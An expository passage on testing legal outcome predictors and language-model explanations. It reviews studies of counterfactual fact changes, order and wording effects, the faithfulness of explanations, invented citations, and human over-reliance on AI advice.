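If the prediction changes to a win for the competitor when she deletes the security measures, the new prediction conflicts with precedent A. The predictor may have failed to detect the agreement or given it too little weight. But courts do not always follow precedents, and the prediction may reflect a real trend in recent decisions. She should check whether courts still follow precedent A before dismissing the prediction.

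If the figure stays the same when she adds the disclosure to outsiders, the result is harder to interpret. The predictor may not have used the new sentence, or it may give the agreement decisive weight, which the precedents allow. If the figure rises, something is wrong, because no lawyer would argue that disclosing information to outsiders helps to keep it secret.

If a prediction changes at the wrong point, the error matters most to clients whose facts are close to the legal limit. Suppose tenants must report a leak within 14 days, but the predictor uses a limit of 30. It will still be right about everyone who reported in the first week, but it can be wrong about tenants who reported between days 15 and 30.

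### Networks that learned only some of the rules

In 1993 Trevor Bench-Capon tested neural networks on a set of rules that he had invented, so he knew the right answer to every case. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software. The rules concern a benefit that pays people's expenses for visiting a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions:

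- She has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
- She has paid at least four of her last five contributions.
- She is the patient's spouse.
- She is not absent from the UK.
- Her savings do not exceed £3,000.
- She lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an outpatient.

The networks received these facts as numbers, along with 52 irrelevant ones, and learned from 2,400 applicants, half of them eligible. In 1993, they correctly classified about 99% of new applicants of the same kind.

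This did not require learning all six conditions. Ineligible applicants failed about four conditions on average, so a program that checked only four of the six would have been right in 98.95% of cases. To find out what the networks had learned, Steging and colleagues built test sets in which every applicant met all the conditions except possibly one. In one set only age and sex varied, and in another only the distance and the type of patient. They also trained networks on near misses, where each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. The table gives approximate accuracy for the simplest network.

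| Training data | Ordinary test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary applicants | 99% | 52% | 50% |
| 50,000 ordinary applicants | 99.8% | 60% | 64% |
| 2,400 with near misses | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 with near misses | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97% |

The network in the first row had learned almost nothing about age or distance. Always answering "not eligible" would have scored 57.5% on the age test. Training on twenty times as much data of the same kind helped only a little, but training on near misses helped a lot.

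Varying the applicant's age to find where the prediction changed revealed another error. Even after training on near misses, the 1993 networks switched to "eligible" at about 45 for women and 50 for men, instead of 60 and 65. In the repeat experiment, networks trained on 50,000 applicants, including near misses, switched at the correct ages.

Steging and colleagues found a similar gap with real rules, the Dutch law on when someone must pay for damage. One requirement is that the wrongful act can be attributed to the person who committed it. Networks trained on 500 examples were right in 98% to 99% of ordinary test cases. But when only this requirement was missing, the correct output was 0, meaning that the person does not have to pay, and the most complex network's average output was 0.875, close to the 1 that means the person must pay.

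Court data could easily hide the same problem. If most unsuccessful claims have several defects, a predictor can be very accurate without recognising all of them, but it will wrongly predict success for a claim whose only defect is one it misses. But these experiments used tables of invented cases, so they don't show how often this happens with predictors that read judgments.

### Changing one decisive fact in real cases

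Researchers have recently run similar tests on texts. For *JPO* (2026), legal experts edited one fact in each of 500 criminal cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury, so that the outcome should change. The researchers then measured how often a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its answer accordingly. They report that their method, which trains the model to write structured legal reasoning, made it substantially more responsive to decisive facts. Another model wrote the reasoning in the training examples after seeing the verdict, and at first its reasoning worked backwards from that verdict. Instructions that prevented this led to markedly better results on the edited cases. A changed answer shows that the prediction depends on the edited fact, but not that the written reasoning produced the prediction, although the researchers take their results as evidence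 that it did.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built a much larger collection of 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases covering 261 charges. In one version of each pair, the facts establish the charge. In the other, a language model has changed one decisive condition so that the facts no longer establish it, for example because the defendant lacked criminal responsibility. Criminal-law annotators inspected a sample. Two language models fine-tuned on these pairs were right about 99% of the time on new pairs.

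Wang and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned models on cases from two other collections, after removing decisive evidence or leaving only the accusation. The models still declared the charge established in 94% to 97% of these cases. They may have learned to recognise traces of the editing rather than the missing legal condition.

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) reports a similar problem with a model trained on Chinese cases that software had rewritten to make the defendant innocent. The model wrongly predicted guilt in 48% of rewritten cases from another Chinese collection and in 83% of real acquittals from South Korea. Differences in law and language may explain part of the gap, but both studies are good reasons to test predictors on real pairs of similar cases as well as on edited ones.

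### Changing only the wording

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked language models whether the facts of an ECtHR case showed a violation of Article 8, which protects private and family life. They then reworded the question without changing the facts or the article. The five models they tested this way changed their verdicts in 14% to 23% of cases.

Asking about Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) instead of Article 8 changed the models' verdicts in 31% to 59% of cases. There is no correct percentage, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Some of the changes were probably due to the new wording rather than the new legal question. Each model received only 30 cases, and all were open models much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

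### Deleting the sentences behind a prediction

A what-if test can also check an explanation. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, trained a network to predict which statutes are relevant to a case. As an explanation, it highlights up to three sentences for each predicted statute. The researchers calculated two scores:

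- Necessity is the share of predictions that disappear when the highlighted sentences are deleted.
- Sufficiency is the share that remain when the network receives only those sentences.

Necessity was 0.43 and sufficiency 0.709 for Indian cases, compared with 0.122 and 0.902 for ECtHR cases. These scores depend only on whether the model's answer changes, whereas the sufficiency and comprehensiveness measures discussed earlier track its confidence.

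In 57% of the Indian predictions, the network still predicted the statute without the sentences that supposedly explained it. For the ECtHR, the figure was 88%. Pawar and colleagues think that long, repetitive case descriptions are a likely reason. If three paragraphs mention an applicant's bruises, deleting one leaves the evidence in the other two. A network that predicts a common article for almost any text would also have low necessity and high sufficiency. The researchers did not repeat the test with randomly chosen sentences, which could have ruled this out.

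Like those earlier measures, neither score shows whether a sentence is legally relevant. A lawyer who wants to know what happens if she cannot prove the bruises has to remove every mention of them.

### The same evidence in a different order

The order of the evidence should not affect a finding of guilt. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested whether it affects the judgments of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of 120 judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople from an earlier study.

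| | Incriminating evidence first | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave more weight to what they read last, although the effect was much weaker in GPT-5.2. When they also had to give a rating halfway through, the effect grew to about 1.8 points for both people and GPT-4o, and to 0.6 for GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect but did not remove it. The models had to answer with only a number, so the results may not apply to models that write out their reasoning first.

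The order of evidence in a lawyer's summary may differ from the order in which the judge will hear it, so sensitivity to order is a weakness even in a predictor meant to forecast human judges who share it. The lawyer can run the predictor with both orders and distrust any conclusion that changes.

### Changing the advocate

Lawyers may also give a predictor arguments along with the facts. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much the quality of those arguments matters. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments for each side, and 20 models or versions of models acted as judges. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if argument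 quality made no difference.

The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time on average, depending on the AI judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to just over 90% of the time. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle warns that persuadable judges give an advantage to people who can afford the best advocates.

Judges are supposed to listen to arguments, and these appeals have no agreed right answer, so this is not simply a failure. A better argument may also raise a legal point that the judge would have missed. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence that the legal content of the arguments mattered, but the effect was small.

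Changing the order of the arguments is a clearer test because it adds no legal content. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Some of these changes may be random. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest rate, gave its usual answer about 92% of the time when it received no arguments. A model that consistent can give different answers in up to 15% of repeated pairs, so chance alone could explain Gemini's 11%. For most of the other models, the effect was too large to be explained by chance alone.

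The model with the highest rate, GPT-5-nano on its minimal reasoning setting, had also seemed the least persuadable. Its answers depended little on the advocate because it was bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones. So a prediction that hardly changes when the lawyer improves her argument may not be based on the merits.

The answer can also depend on whether the lawyer asks again in the same conversation. Suttle and Lillis gave models an argument against their first answer, either in a new conversation or as a reply to that answer. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases in a new conversation and in 55% when the argument came as a reply. For one version of GPT-5.1, the figures were 19% in a new conversation and 6% as a reply. A lawyer who types "What if the company had told outsiders?" under an earlier prediction may therefore be measuring how the model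 responds to being challenged. Starting a new conversation for each version of the facts is safer.

### Facts that do not change alone

A what-if test requires changing one fact and leaving the rest as they are, which is often impossible. If a lawyer deletes the nondisclosure agreement from the valve case, a later sentence may still accuse the competitor of breaching it. The agreement may also be the main evidence that the competitor knew the design was confidential, so deleting it could remove a second factor. She has to rewrite the story until it is consistent again, and then she can't tell which edit changed the prediction.

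The law can make the effect of one fact depend on others. Under the Dutch rules that Steging and colleagues used, breaching a statutory duty can make an act unlawful, which helps the injured person's claim, but it also adds a requirement that the duty be meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Adding a breach can therefore help or hurt the claim, and a tester who always expects it to help will count some correct predictions as errors.

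Readers may also misunderstand variations that software produces. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes an experiment in which US judges saw what-if explanations of a score that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. One version showed a defendant with one missed court date instead of two. At first, the judges almost always mistook such changes for new facts about the defendant and revised their decisions. A lawyer who changes the facts herself is less likely to make this mistake.

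### How much does a passed test prove?

Testing a predictor on changed facts also requires someone to know the right answer. Bench-Capon could look it up in his own rules, but the two precedents settle only some versions of the valve case, and experienced judges disagreed about every appeal that Suttle and Lillis used. A lawyer can still test the predictor on versions of her case that she is sure about. If it gets those wrong, she has little reason to trust it on the version she is unsure about.

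A lawyer learns less when the predictor gets her altered versions of a case right than when it gets one wrong. If the results are independent, a predictor that fails one in five such tests will still pass five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It would take about 14 passes in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Few lawyers will write 14 versions of a case before advising a client, but a vendor could test thousands and publish the results for each legal issue.

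Even thousands of tests may all miss the same gap. A set that varied only contributions, marriage, residence and savings would not have revealed that the welfare networks ignored age and distance. The tests also examine only the predictor's answers, so they cannot distinguish a network that uses a legal concept from one that relies on words that usually accompany it. Concept erasure, by contrast, tries to test whether a network uses the concept internally. A pass is most useful to a lawyer when the test case is close to her client's and changes the fact that the other side is most likely to dispute.

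## Can language models write legal explanations that a lawyer can rely on?

Instead of running what-if tests, the tenant's lawyer could ask a language model to predict the outcome and explain it. Within seconds she would have a page about the lease, the leak and the landlord's duties, in the kind of language she uses in court. She could use the arguments if their legal claims are correct. But the page won't help her decide whether to trust the prediction unless it shows what the prediction depended on.

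### Four ways to get reasons with a prediction

The simplest way is to tell the model to follow the steps a court would take. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to decide complaints to the European Court of Human Rights about freedom of expression (Article 10). The court examines whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression and, if so, whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. One prompt set out these steps. Another gave the model the court's official guide and told it to work out the steps itself. Without any guidance, the model still covered about 96% of the steps, so it had evidently learned them in training.

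A model may reproduce the law incorrectly from its training, so other systems retrieve legal sources and add them to the prompt. *NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) does this for appeals to the Supreme Court of India. It adds the statutes and precedents relevant to an appeal, or the three decisions with the most similar embeddings from a collection of 56,387. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, then predicts whether the appeal will succeed and writes an explanation.

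Some systems combine a trained classifier with a language model. In *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to propose the most likely charges in a Chinese criminal case. Retrieval software found the most similar earlier case for each charge, and a language model compared these precedents with the facts and chose a charge. On 1,698 recent cases, GPT-3.5 alone named the right charge 58% of the time and a fine-tuned BERT 81%, while the combined system, with BERT as its classifier, reached 94%.

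*RLJP* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) has the language model write rules instead. The model reads cases that ended in the same charge and writes what they have in common as a formal rule. It then tests the rule on cases with very similar facts but different charges, and rewrites the parts that led to wrong answers. A lawyer can read and dispute such a rule, but the model still decides whether the facts satisfy it.

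### From a case file to an explanation

Nair and Anish (2026), in *Vichara*, describe a system for Indian appeals and show its output for a dispute about trees. In 1969 a court had held that a sale of standing trees was not a sale of goods, so no sales tax was due. The state asked for a review because its lawyer had overlooked an amendment. Under the amendment, standing timber counts as goods if the contract provides for cutting it. Vichara, here using GPT-4o mini, handled the case in six steps:

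1. A trained network labelled each sentence by its role, such as fact, argument, precedent or ruling.
2. The language model read the facts and filled in a form with the parties, the issue and what each side wanted. It recorded correctly that the state wanted the tax to apply, but entered "the Court" as the opposing party.
3. It extracted "decision points", each with an issue, the authority that decided it, the outcome and the reasoning. According to one of them, the timber was goods because the contract provided for cutting it.
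4. It kept only the decisions of the court hearing the appeal and summarised that court's ruling.
5. It compared the ruling with what the state wanted and predicted "appeal granted".
6. It received this prediction along with the earlier results, and wrote an explanation under five headings, from the facts to the conclusion.

The explanation is clear, and a lawyer could check its two main claims, about the amendment and the contract. One decision point wrongly gives the old 1969 ruling as the outcome, but this did not affect the prediction.

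The explanation ends with the claim that the court "is expected to rule" for the state, but the document given to Vichara already contains the court's finding that the sale was a sale of goods. Vichara's accuracy of 82% on 3,044 appeals is therefore better evidence of how well it reads decisions than of how well it forecasts them.

### What the ratings reward

Nair and Anish asked three practising advocates, each with seven or eight years of experience, to rate 25 explanations from each of four models on a scale from 1 to 5. "Linking" in the table measures how well the explanation connects the facts to the predicted outcome. METEOR is an automatic metric that compares the explanation's wording with that of an expert's explanation.

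| Model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | METEOR | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 21.9 | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 20.6 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 19.1 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 23.8 | 72% |

The advocates clearly preferred GPT-4o mini, while METEOR and most of the other automatic metrics favoured Qwen. The advocates are the better guide, because an explanation can be good without sharing many words with the expert's version. But their ratings don't track accuracy either. Mistral came second with them although its predictions were the least accurate, and Llama was more often right but got much lower ratings. (The accuracy figures come from thousands of cases and the ratings from 25 explanations per model, so the comparison is rough.)

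Nigam and colleagues also had legal professionals rate explanations on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for appeals with a single outcome.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the judgment | 62% | 5.2 |
| Summary and statutes | 67% | 5.5 |
| Summary and precedents | 62% | 4.6 |
| Summary, statutes and precedents | 65% | 5.4 |
| Facts only | 51% | 4.5 |
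| Facts, statutes and precedents | 51% | 3.9 |

Nigam and colleagues conclude that legal sources improve both predictions and explanations. Their figures support this for statutes, but precedents on their own lowered the rating, and adding both statutes and precedents to the facts produced the worst explanations. The model may have been too small to handle the extra text well.

Even the gain from statutes may not carry over to pending cases, because the statutes used were those the court later cited. The researchers had also instructed the software to include the ruling in its summaries, but the model evidently made poor use of it, since its accuracy was 62%.

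GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model, and Raina and colleagues could compare its reasoning with the court's own. Three law students with training in ECtHR law rated how fully the model dealt with each step in 22 cases. Setting out the steps in the prompt raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. Accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case. Always predicting a violation would also have scored 77%. The reasoning behind correct predictions averaged 4.27, and the reasoning behind wrong ones averaged 4.20. A lawyer could not have used the quality of the reasoning to identify the wrong predictions, though with so few cases a modest link between good reasoning and correct predictions is possible.

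One of the cases, *Tergek v. Türkiye*, concerned photocopies sent to a prisoner. GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a finding that the interference was unlawful. That finding would have settled the case for the prisoner, but the model moved to the next step without deciding the point. It had relied on a Turkish court decision that the country's Constitutional Court had overturned. It also missed the practical reason that persuaded the ECtHR: prison staff could not reasonably search large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages. A human rights lawyer would notice that the model had left lawfulness undecided, but might not notice that it had missed this reason.

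### Did the reasons produce the prediction?

None of these ratings measures whether the stated reasons led to the prediction. A model could base its prediction on the name of the Harbour Street advice centre and still get full marks for linking by writing a paragraph about the leak. Vichara's last step gives the model the predicted outcome to explain, so the model would justify a wrong outcome just as easily.

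Vichara's intermediate steps affect its predictions. When Nair and Anish removed the decision points, accuracy on a set of 56 cases fell from 80% to 72%, a difference of about five cases. This does not show that the final text reports which decision points mattered.

Most of GPT-5.4's reasoning is hidden. On average, the model produced 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (words or parts of words) of hidden reasoning per case, depending on the prompt, and 960 to 1,340 tokens of visible explanation. OpenAI returns at most a short summary of the hidden reasoning, and with the simplest prompt that summary was empty half the time.

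Sadhu and colleagues found that swapping one article of the Convention for another often left a model's verdict unchanged. They also ran a stricter test on nondisclosure agreements, asking whether a contract contained one obligation and then whether it contained a different one. For 12 of the contracts, the correct answers differed, so a model that used the obligation in the question should have changed its answer every time. The six models changed their answers in only 50% to 67% of these cases, although most of their explanations named the right obligation.

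In another test, the researchers replaced the name of the cited precedent in passages from US court opinions with "Doe v. Roe". The models had to choose which legal rule the precedent stood for, and their choice changed at most 22% of the time. The rest of the passage may be enough to identify the rule, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But it means that a precedent's name in an explanation is poor evidence that the model relied on that precedent.

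Tools that retrieve documents have a similar problem. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports a test outside law in which Llama-3.1-70B had to identify the document whose removal would change its answer most. It identified the correct document for 26% of 200 questions. A legal research tool that presents one case as the decisive precedent could be wrong in the same way.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a reason to expect such errors. A model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without separate access to how it produced the answer. The paper also argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit these explanations, partly because a model's answers vary from run to run. Test results also depend on the grading method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three automatic grading methods rated between 70% and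 83% of the same 10,276 outputs as faithful.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, and concludes that models' explanations do help. A lawyer can apply this idea to the valve case. Suppose the model writes that the company should win mainly because of the nondisclosure agreement. The company's predicted chance of winning should then fall if she deletes the agreement from the facts and asks again in a new conversation. If the figure stays the same, she should discount the explanation. But an explanation can pass this test and still leave out a shortcut the model used, such as the advice centre's name.

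### Weighing differences between cases

Good legal reasons often depend on whether a difference from a precedent matters. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* tests this with invented trade secret cases, each described by four factors. The models also received CATO's hierarchy of factors and legal concerns, and exact rules for using it. They had three tasks:

- **Find the distinctions.** These are strengths of the precedent's winner that the new case lacks, and strengths of the other side that only the new case has.
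- **Judge one distinction.** As in CATO, a side can play down a missing factor if another one supports the same concern, and otherwise the opponent can emphasise the difference. A weak link to a concern doesn't count if an opposing factor has a strong link to it.
- **Find all the significant distinctions.** A distinction is significant if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot play it down.

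A simple program computed the correct answers to 253 problems for each task. The researchers tested five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a version of Qwen3 that answers directly.

| Task | Weakest reasoning model | Best reasoning model | Qwen3 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the distinctions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Judge one distinction | 65% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 92% (GPT-5) | 30% |
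| Find all the significant ones | 11% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 34% (Qwen3) | 0% |

Scores on the last task understate how well the models do because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a problem has four distinctions and a model judges each correctly 76% of the time, it gets all four right in only a third of problems. This explains only part of GPT-5's low score. At 92% per distinction, it should have solved about 72% of such problems, but it solved fewer than 34%.

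In one example, a model called a distinction significant because it overlooked another factor that supported the same issue through a different path in the hierarchy. A lawyer who read only the conclusion would have prepared to argue over a difference that her opponent could easily play down.

The models also wrote more before wrong answers than before right ones. GPT-5 used 4,456 tokens on average when it judged a distinction wrongly and 3,081 when it judged one correctly. The paper suggests that models get lost in unproductive reasoning, but they may simply write more and make more mistakes on harder problems.

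All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The program that computed the test's correct answers finds every route through the hierarchy, so for now a tool could use that program to weigh the distinctions and the language model only to put the result into prose. Someone would still have to check that the factors are right.

### When there is nothing to cite

When no precedent supports the client, the honest answer is to say so, but early language models almost never declined to answer. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), researchers asked four models how US federal courts had disposed of particular appeals. GPT-4 declined at most 0.2% of the time, and GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 never declined.

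*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which a model reads an excerpt from a US court opinion and chooses the legal rule for which the court cited a precedent. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, the researchers replaced the correct rule with a wrong one, so the right answer is "none of these". Buyers of legal research tools have reason to ask how a tool performs on these questions, because one that always picks an answer will look just as confident when it has found nothing.

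A model asked for an argument could also invent a factor. Suppose the competitor's lawyer in the valve case asks for the best argument from precedent B, and the model adds that the company told outsiders about the design. Precedent B would then fit much better, but the claim would be false, and checking that precedent B exists would not reveal the mistake. This risk is realistic, since GPT-4 found factors in drug-stop opinions where a legal expert had found none.

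### Invented and misdescribed precedents

The best-known failure of language models in legal writing is inventing cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models gave false answers to between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of questions about federal court cases. Models have improved greatly since then, but prominent law firms were still filing documents with invented material in April 2026. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number grew from year to year. This count does not give an error rate because it leaves out filings that relied on AI without such errors.

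Legal research tools reduce the problem by retrieving real documents, but they do not eliminate it. Magesh and colleagues (2025), cited in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), found that such tools still gave some wrong answers and some that their sources did not support. Current products may do better, but buyers would need to ask for recent error rates to know.

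*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) shows that supplying the relevant statutes can reduce false legal references. A law graduate checked every statute and precedent that three older models mentioned in their exam answers. With a few example answers in the prompt, 31% of the references by OpenAI's o3 were false. Adding the relevant statutes lowered this to 23%. The share fell from 18% to 5% for Claude 3 Opus but only from 12% to 10% for GPT-4o.

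Software can also check citations. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5, which could search for sources, caught 84% of the errors, but its F-score was 55%. Together, these figures imply that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. A lawyer may accept many false alarms to avoid a sanction, but she will still have to look up each case herself.

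A real case cited for the wrong point is harder to catch than an invented one, because someone has to read the case to find the error. Suppose a model writes that under precedent A, a company that discloses its design in negotiations keeps its trade secret. Precedent A exists and the plaintiff won, so a quick check would find nothing wrong. But that plaintiff had a nondisclosure agreement, and the precedent does not help a company without one. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* therefore argues that tests should check whether the source supports the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and at that stage of the proceedings.

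### Can AI evaluators check the explanations?

Expert ratings are expensive, so researchers increasingly use another language model to grade explanations, with mixed results. In *AppellateGen* (2026), an AI evaluator's scores for 50 appeal cases agreed fairly well with those of four legal experts, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.77. Raina and colleagues used three newer evaluators, whose scores had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the law students' average ratings. One possible reason is that most of GPT-5.4's explanations scored 4 or 5, which leaves little variation for the evaluators to match. All three evaluators still ranked the prompts in the same order as the students did.

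Cai, Wang and colleagues reported a more worrying result in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026). They gave 14 AI evaluators questions about images, such as charts and medical scans, each with a proposed answer and sometimes an explanation supporting it.

| Average over 14 evaluators | No explanation | Ordinary justification | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
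| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% |

The explanations made the evaluators more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, without clearly improving their ability to tell them apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who measured only accuracy would hardly have noticed this effect. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no more effect than ordinary justifications. Generic text that did not support the answer slightly increased rejections, so the greater acceptance came from the supporting content rather than from the presence of an explanation.

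The effect did not hold for two of the newer evaluators, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, which rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. The experiment also did not involve law, and an evaluator that can compare an explanation with the court's reasoning may be harder to mislead. But that reasoning is not yet available in a pending case. An AI evaluator that has only the facts and a fluent explanation is in much the same position as the evaluators in this experiment, so its approval should not count as an independent check.

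### How much should a good explanation change a lawyer's mind?

Written reasons are useful to a lawyer preparing an argument. A language model can produce a structured draft for either side, even in an area of law for which nobody has built a factor model. The lawyer can then check each statute and precedent it cites, discard what is wrong and use the rest.

A convincing explanation gives a lawyer little reason to believe a prediction if wrong predictions often come with equally convincing explanations. Suppose a model's predictions are right 75% of the time, and it writes a convincing explanation for 90% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones. After reading a convincing explanation, the lawyer should raise her confidence in the prediction only from 75% to 76%. If only 30% of the wrong predictions came with a convincing explanation, she could raise it to 90%.

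GPT-5.4's right and wrong predictions received nearly identical scores, which suggests that the first scenario is more realistic, at least for someone who judges the text by its thoroughness. She can test this on her own case by asking for the best explanation of the opposite outcome in a separate conversation. If both explanations convince her, neither is a reason to trust the 78%.

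## Do explanations make lawyers more critical or more trusting?

An explanation helps a lawyer decide which predictions to trust only if it leads her to accept more of the right ones or fewer of the wrong ones. If she reads two equally convincing explanations, one for each outcome, she should ignore both, but people don't always treat advice that way. To find out how people respond, researchers have to show them both right and wrong predictions and count how many of each they accept.

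### Counting accepted mistakes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, measured as the share of right outputs that people reject.

Suppose a predictor answers only "win" or "lose" and is right in 80 of 100 cases. A lawyer reviews every prediction and chooses the other outcome when she rejects one, so rejecting a wrong prediction gives her the right answer. Without explanations, she accepts 95% of the right predictions and 70% of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 99% and 90%.

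| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 95% of 80 = 76 | 99% of 80 = 79.2 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 30% of 20 = 6 | 10% of 20 = 2 |
| Correct decisions in total | 82 | 81.2 |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 90% |

Her total hardly changes, so an experiment that measured only accuracy would find almost no effect. But she now catches two of the predictor's 20 mistakes instead of six. The gap between her two acceptance rates shows the problem more clearly, shrinking from 25 percentage points to 9. Explanations that make a lawyer usefully critical widen this gap, while those that only make her more trusting or more suspicious raise or lower both rates.

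Greater trust can still help when the predictor is very good. If it were right in 95 of 100 cases, the same change in her behaviour would raise her total from about 92 to about 95. At these acceptance rates, the explanations do more good than harm once the predictor is right more than 83% of the time. Scepticism can also do harm. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, cite a study in which only about 10% of judges outperformed a tool that predicts reoffending.

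Over-reliance figures also need a baseline. A lawyer may agree with a wrong prediction because she made the same mistake on her own, and someone guessing at random between two outcomes would agree with half of the wrong predictions on average. *Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, therefore compares people's first answers with their final ones. It measures how often people switch from a correct answer to a wrong recommendation, and how often they switch from a wrong answer to a correct recommendation.

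### Explanations that raise trust in right and wrong answers alike

Vasconcelos and colleagues report that earlier experiments mostly failed to find that bad explanations alert people to bad predictions, as developers had hoped they would. Where people and AI were about equally good at a task, explanations seemed to make people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, even when humans had written the explanations. On the questions the AI got wrong, people did worse than they would have without help.

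Experience may not stop people from trusting an AI too much. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study of 228 experienced evaluators who reviewed innovation proposals. The evaluators followed AI recommendations that contradicted an expert panel's decisions, and passed up promising ideas. They deferred to the AI even more when it gave a narrative explanation, including when the AI was wrong. These evaluators resemble lawyers more than most participants in such research do, because they were judging written material in a field they knew.

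Matschak and colleagues looked for the reasons behind this effect in an online experiment. With the help of an AI, 200 people sorted items into price classes, but only some saw which features had led to each recommendation. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, and perceived transparency by itself was associated with fewer switches from a correct answer to a wrong one. But people who found the system transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more such switches. The researchers found no comparable effects on switches from wrong answers to correct ones.

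The experimenters controlled who saw explanations but not how much people trusted the system, so these links are less certain than a direct comparison of the two groups would be. Still, the shift of responsibility is plausible in a law firm, where a junior lawyer who sees three precedents under a prediction may assume that somebody has already checked them.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 experiments. People given AI predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by about half a standard deviation. But they did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people given predictions alone, which is less than one percentage point if scores typically differ from the average by 10 points. In the experiments with the lowest risk of bias, the gain from explanations was 0.05 standard deviations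 and not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Haag's analysis covers only accuracy. As the example of the 100 predictions shows, accuracy can barely change even when over-reliance rises or falls sharply.

### When checking is easier than doing the work

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people accept wrong answers partly because checking them takes too much effort. If reading an explanation takes as long as solving the problem, many people will do neither. They expected explanations to reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

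Five studies with a total of 731 people tested this using mazes. Participants had to choose the right exit out of four, and an AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The explanation was a coloured line from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line went through a wall.

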